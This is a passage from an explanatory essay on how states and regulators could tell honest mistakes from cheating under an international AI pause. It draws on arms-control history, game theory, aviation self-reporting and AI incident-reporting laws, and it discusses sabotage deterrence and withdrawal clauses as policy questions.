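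If events in different years are independent, 32 cheats and 38 honest parties will have an event in each of two years, so the probability that a party with events in both years is cheating is about 46 percent. After events in three years in a row, it is 77 percent.

But honest errors often repeat. A party whose faulty sensor set off the first alarm will probably set off another if nobody replaces the sensor. Suppose 80 percent of the honest parties that had one event have a second for the same reason. Then 152 honest parties and 32 cheats have two events, and the probability that such a party is cheating is still 17 percent, the same as after one event.

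A rival can learn more by getting the innocent cause of an event fixed. Suppose that after a repair only 5 percent of the honest parties have another event, while cheats have them as often as before. If a second event occurs, the probability of cheating is then 77 percent. Even a rival that suspects cheating therefore has a reason to offer technical help.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If 30 percent of parties cheat instead of 5 percent, the probability that a single event was cheating rises to 63 percent. Koch and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to cheat, so evidence that leaves a more trusting observer in doubt could reasonably convince them.

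### What retaliation does to honest parties

Game theorists call this kind of unreliable evidence "noise". In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so each can punish a breach in a later round. The harshest approach is the "grim strategy", in which a player permanently stops cooperating after the first breach. It deters cheating well if everyone sees correctly, as in Gan's model, where inspectors never raise a false alarm.

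Ending an agreement after the first suspicious event works badly when mistakes can look like cheating. If two honest states each have a suspicious event in 20 percent of years, the chance that neither has one is 64 percent over one year but only 11 percent over five. On average, the agreement would collapse in its third year, even though both states had kept it.

A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by keeping the rule and then copies whatever the other player seemed to do in the last round. Suppose two states use it, and each misreads the other 20 percent of the time, whether the other kept the rule or broke it. A false alarm leads to a real breach, which the other state then copies. Within about five years, each is breaking the rule nearly half the time, though neither wanted to. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this pattern "a long echo of alternating retaliations".

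If both states instead retaliate for only one in three apparent breaches, each ends up breaking the rule about 8 percent of the time. But this weakens deterrence. Cheating raises the chance of retaliation from 20 to 80 percent when the other state retaliates for every apparent breach, but only from about 7 to 27 percent when it retaliates for one in three. Each act of retaliation must therefore hurt three times as much to deter the same temptation.

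A state could also wait for suspicious events in two consecutive years before retaliating. It would then retaliate against 4 percent of honest parties and 64 percent of cheats, a much better ratio. But a cheat would go unpunished for the first year, and one that cheated only every other year would have two events in a row just 16 percent of the time. In Gan's example of an AI pause, the response window starts at 12 months and shrinks, so a second annual report would come too late. Waiting for a second event would work only if inspectors reported much more often than once a year.

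Tolerance can also encourage a rival to go further. Before the Soviet Union built its radar near Krasnoyarsk, it put other radars as far as 400 kilometers from its border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that these were a test of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits, and that American silence contributed to the decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar farther inland.

### Should rivals help a violator or punish it?

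Chayes and Chayes belong to what political scientists call the managerial school, which treats most breaches as problems for the parties to solve together. They argue that governments tend to comply even when nobody threatens them. Officials have little time to reassess every rule, so they usually follow the existing ones, and they generally feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions expensive, hard to organize and often ineffective.

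Managers prefer to clarify the rule, help states that can't follow it, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. For example, the United States covered some missile silos with opaque shelters during construction work, although both sides had promised in the 1972 SALT I agreement on nuclear missiles not to hide their weapons from satellites. The two governments dealt with the dispute by writing a ban on such shelters into the next treaty, SALT II, which never took effect.

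Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly comply without much enforcement, but they think the managers draw the wrong lesson from this. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. The orchestras in her district rehearse 75 percent less than they used to but make no more mistakes than those in a neighboring district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

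States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely negotiate ones they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what states would have done without it. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and SALT II would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

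Deeper agreements make cheating more profitable, so they need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country can punish a breach for two periods. Even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, don't fit this argument because they required large cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the Soviet Union's past conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but a similar answer could explain away almost any demanding treaty that states kept voluntarily. A fair test would compare equally demanding agreements with and without enforcement, but strongly enforced ones are rare.

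The record of AI companies fits the enforcement view better, since they have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice and weakened their promises to stop development. A pause between the United States and China would be deeper than either SALT agreement, so few governments should expect it to hold on goodwill alone. The grim strategy supports the deepest agreements, but under it a false alarm would end the agreement. An ambitious AI agreement would therefore need both credible penalties and the managers' methods for finding and removing innocent causes of violations.

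### What follows detection?

The American strategist Fred Iklé posed this question in the title of a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Downs and colleagues draw on it to argue that better monitoring matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. It was also hard for the United States to complain about every excess, because two of its own aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

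*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the two countries handled suspected violations of their nuclear treaties. Each country collected its own evidence with satellites and, later, inspections, then judged for itself whether the other was complying. If it had a concern, it could raise it in a consultative commission set up by the treaty. The other country could explain its conduct, or the two could agree on a new procedure, but no outside judge could impose an answer. If they failed to resolve the concern, political leaders could take over, and either country could eventually withdraw.

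The START commission settled one case before it became a formal accusation. The treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared the result a new missile, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type from an old one, but these two were essentially identical. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container.

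The red box let inspectors tell the missiles apart, but it still left Russia able to deploy hundreds of extra warheads. The United States apparently made a political decision to allow this, so the commission preserved the treaty by letting Russia circumvent one of its limits.

The commission for the INF Treaty failed to settle the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. American diplomats raised the matter in 2013, but the commission held no formal meeting on it until late 2016. The United States first named the missile a year later. It never gave Russia the evidence that the missile tested at a banned range was the one Russia later deployed. The Obama administration was apparently willing to discuss the breach as inadvertent, but only after Russia admitted it. Russia replied that it had no details of the charge.

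In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, both governments at least agreed on what the Soviet Union had built. Podvig and Woolf conclude that commissions work best when the parties share the facts and want the treaty to survive. A government that relies on spies or secret satellites may not be able to share its evidence without exposing its sources. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by using logs and sensors that both sides can examine, which would give an accuser evidence it could share.

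### Rewarding people who report their own mistakes

A commission usually learns of a breach from a rival, but aviation regulators also learn of mistakes from the people who made them. American pilots can report their errors to a confidential system NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot who broke a rule reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty, though it may still record the violation. The waiver applies only if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had no other recorded violation in the previous five years.

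Deliberate breaches get no such protection, and neither do some reckless ones. In 1982 a US appeals court heard the case of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. It reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if he didn't want the coffee to spill.

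A waiver can help regulators separate mistakes from cheating, because honest parties have more reason to use it. In the example of 1,000 parties, suppose 70 percent of honest parties report a suspicious event before anyone asks, but only 10 percent of cheats do. The probability of cheating is then about 3 percent for a reported event and 39 percent for an unreported one. The difference would shrink if cheats learned to report small breaches to hide large ones.

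AI developers must report serious incidents but have much less protection when they do. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". None of these laws waives the penalty for an honest mistake that a developer reports promptly.

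The AI laws also leave out many near misses, the kind of incident that pilots routinely report. California's definition, for example, covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. A developer that finds an open connection in its sandbox before any model uses it may not have to tell anyone, although its competitors could have the same fault. Regulators could offer a waiver for such cases unless someone outside the company has been harmed. But confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation, because anyone in the industry could probably guess which of the few large developers had filed a report.

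### Sanctions and sabotage

Because of false alarms, sanctions also hurt honest parties. Suppose cheating is worth 3 units a year, and rivals impose a sanction after every suspicious event. Cheating raises the yearly chance of a sanction by 60 percentage points, so each sanction must take away at least 5 units to deter it. An honest party has a suspicious event in one year out of five and therefore loses an average of at least one unit a year. If the party gains less than that from the agreement, it will leave or refuse to join.

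Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a much harsher deterrent. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country control over the others, or to escape human control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying, then secretly disrupt the training of the rival's model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, missiles. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this threat already exists and could restrain a race without a treaty, because large data centers are hard to hide or defend.

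However, a rival attacks when it believes a project is too dangerous, and that belief may be wrong. If a government in the example above attacked after a single suspicious event, 83 percent of its targets would be honest. The government might also have little time to check, since waiting could let a real breakout succeed.

Secret sabotage can cause false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training as an advantage because it lets an attacker disguise damage as an ordinary fault. But a developer whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may then suspect sabotage, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Unnoticed sabotage is also a poor warning, since the target doesn't know it has been punished.

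Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger of misreading and recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and report only whether it complied. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, respond that the standoff would be stable only if states could clearly see and reliably disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but let in a rival's spies. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

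States that can see a rival's projects clearly would find a treaty easier to verify, and they could ask questions, seek repairs and impose sanctions before turning to sabotage. Without that visibility, they are more likely to attack the wrong project. Sabotage therefore makes most sense as a last resort, when several independent kinds of evidence support the claim of a breach, and it is dangerous without that evidence.

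### Leaving openly instead of cheating

A state that no longer wants to keep an agreement can also leave it lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a state is more likely to violate an AI agreement if leaving is too difficult. Governments' views of the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly, and a government that feels trapped may cheat. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke examined specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. They mostly set out how a single member could leave.

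Finke proposes limiting the compute used to train a model for five years, while a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If members couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months. The members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

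A four-month notice period also gives more warning than a secret breakout would. In Gan's example, a follower two years into a pause still needs 5.7 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader could use those four months to prepare its own restart.

States have used withdrawal clauses with mixed results. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defenses against terrorists and hostile states. Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal as valid. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

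An exit clause also can't satisfy a state that wants its rivals to remain bound. That may be why Russia, by the American account, broke the INF Treaty instead of leaving it. A state could also cheat first and give notice of withdrawal only when it was ready to race. An AI agreement would have to guard against this by keeping inspectors in the departing state's data centers until the last day of the notice period.
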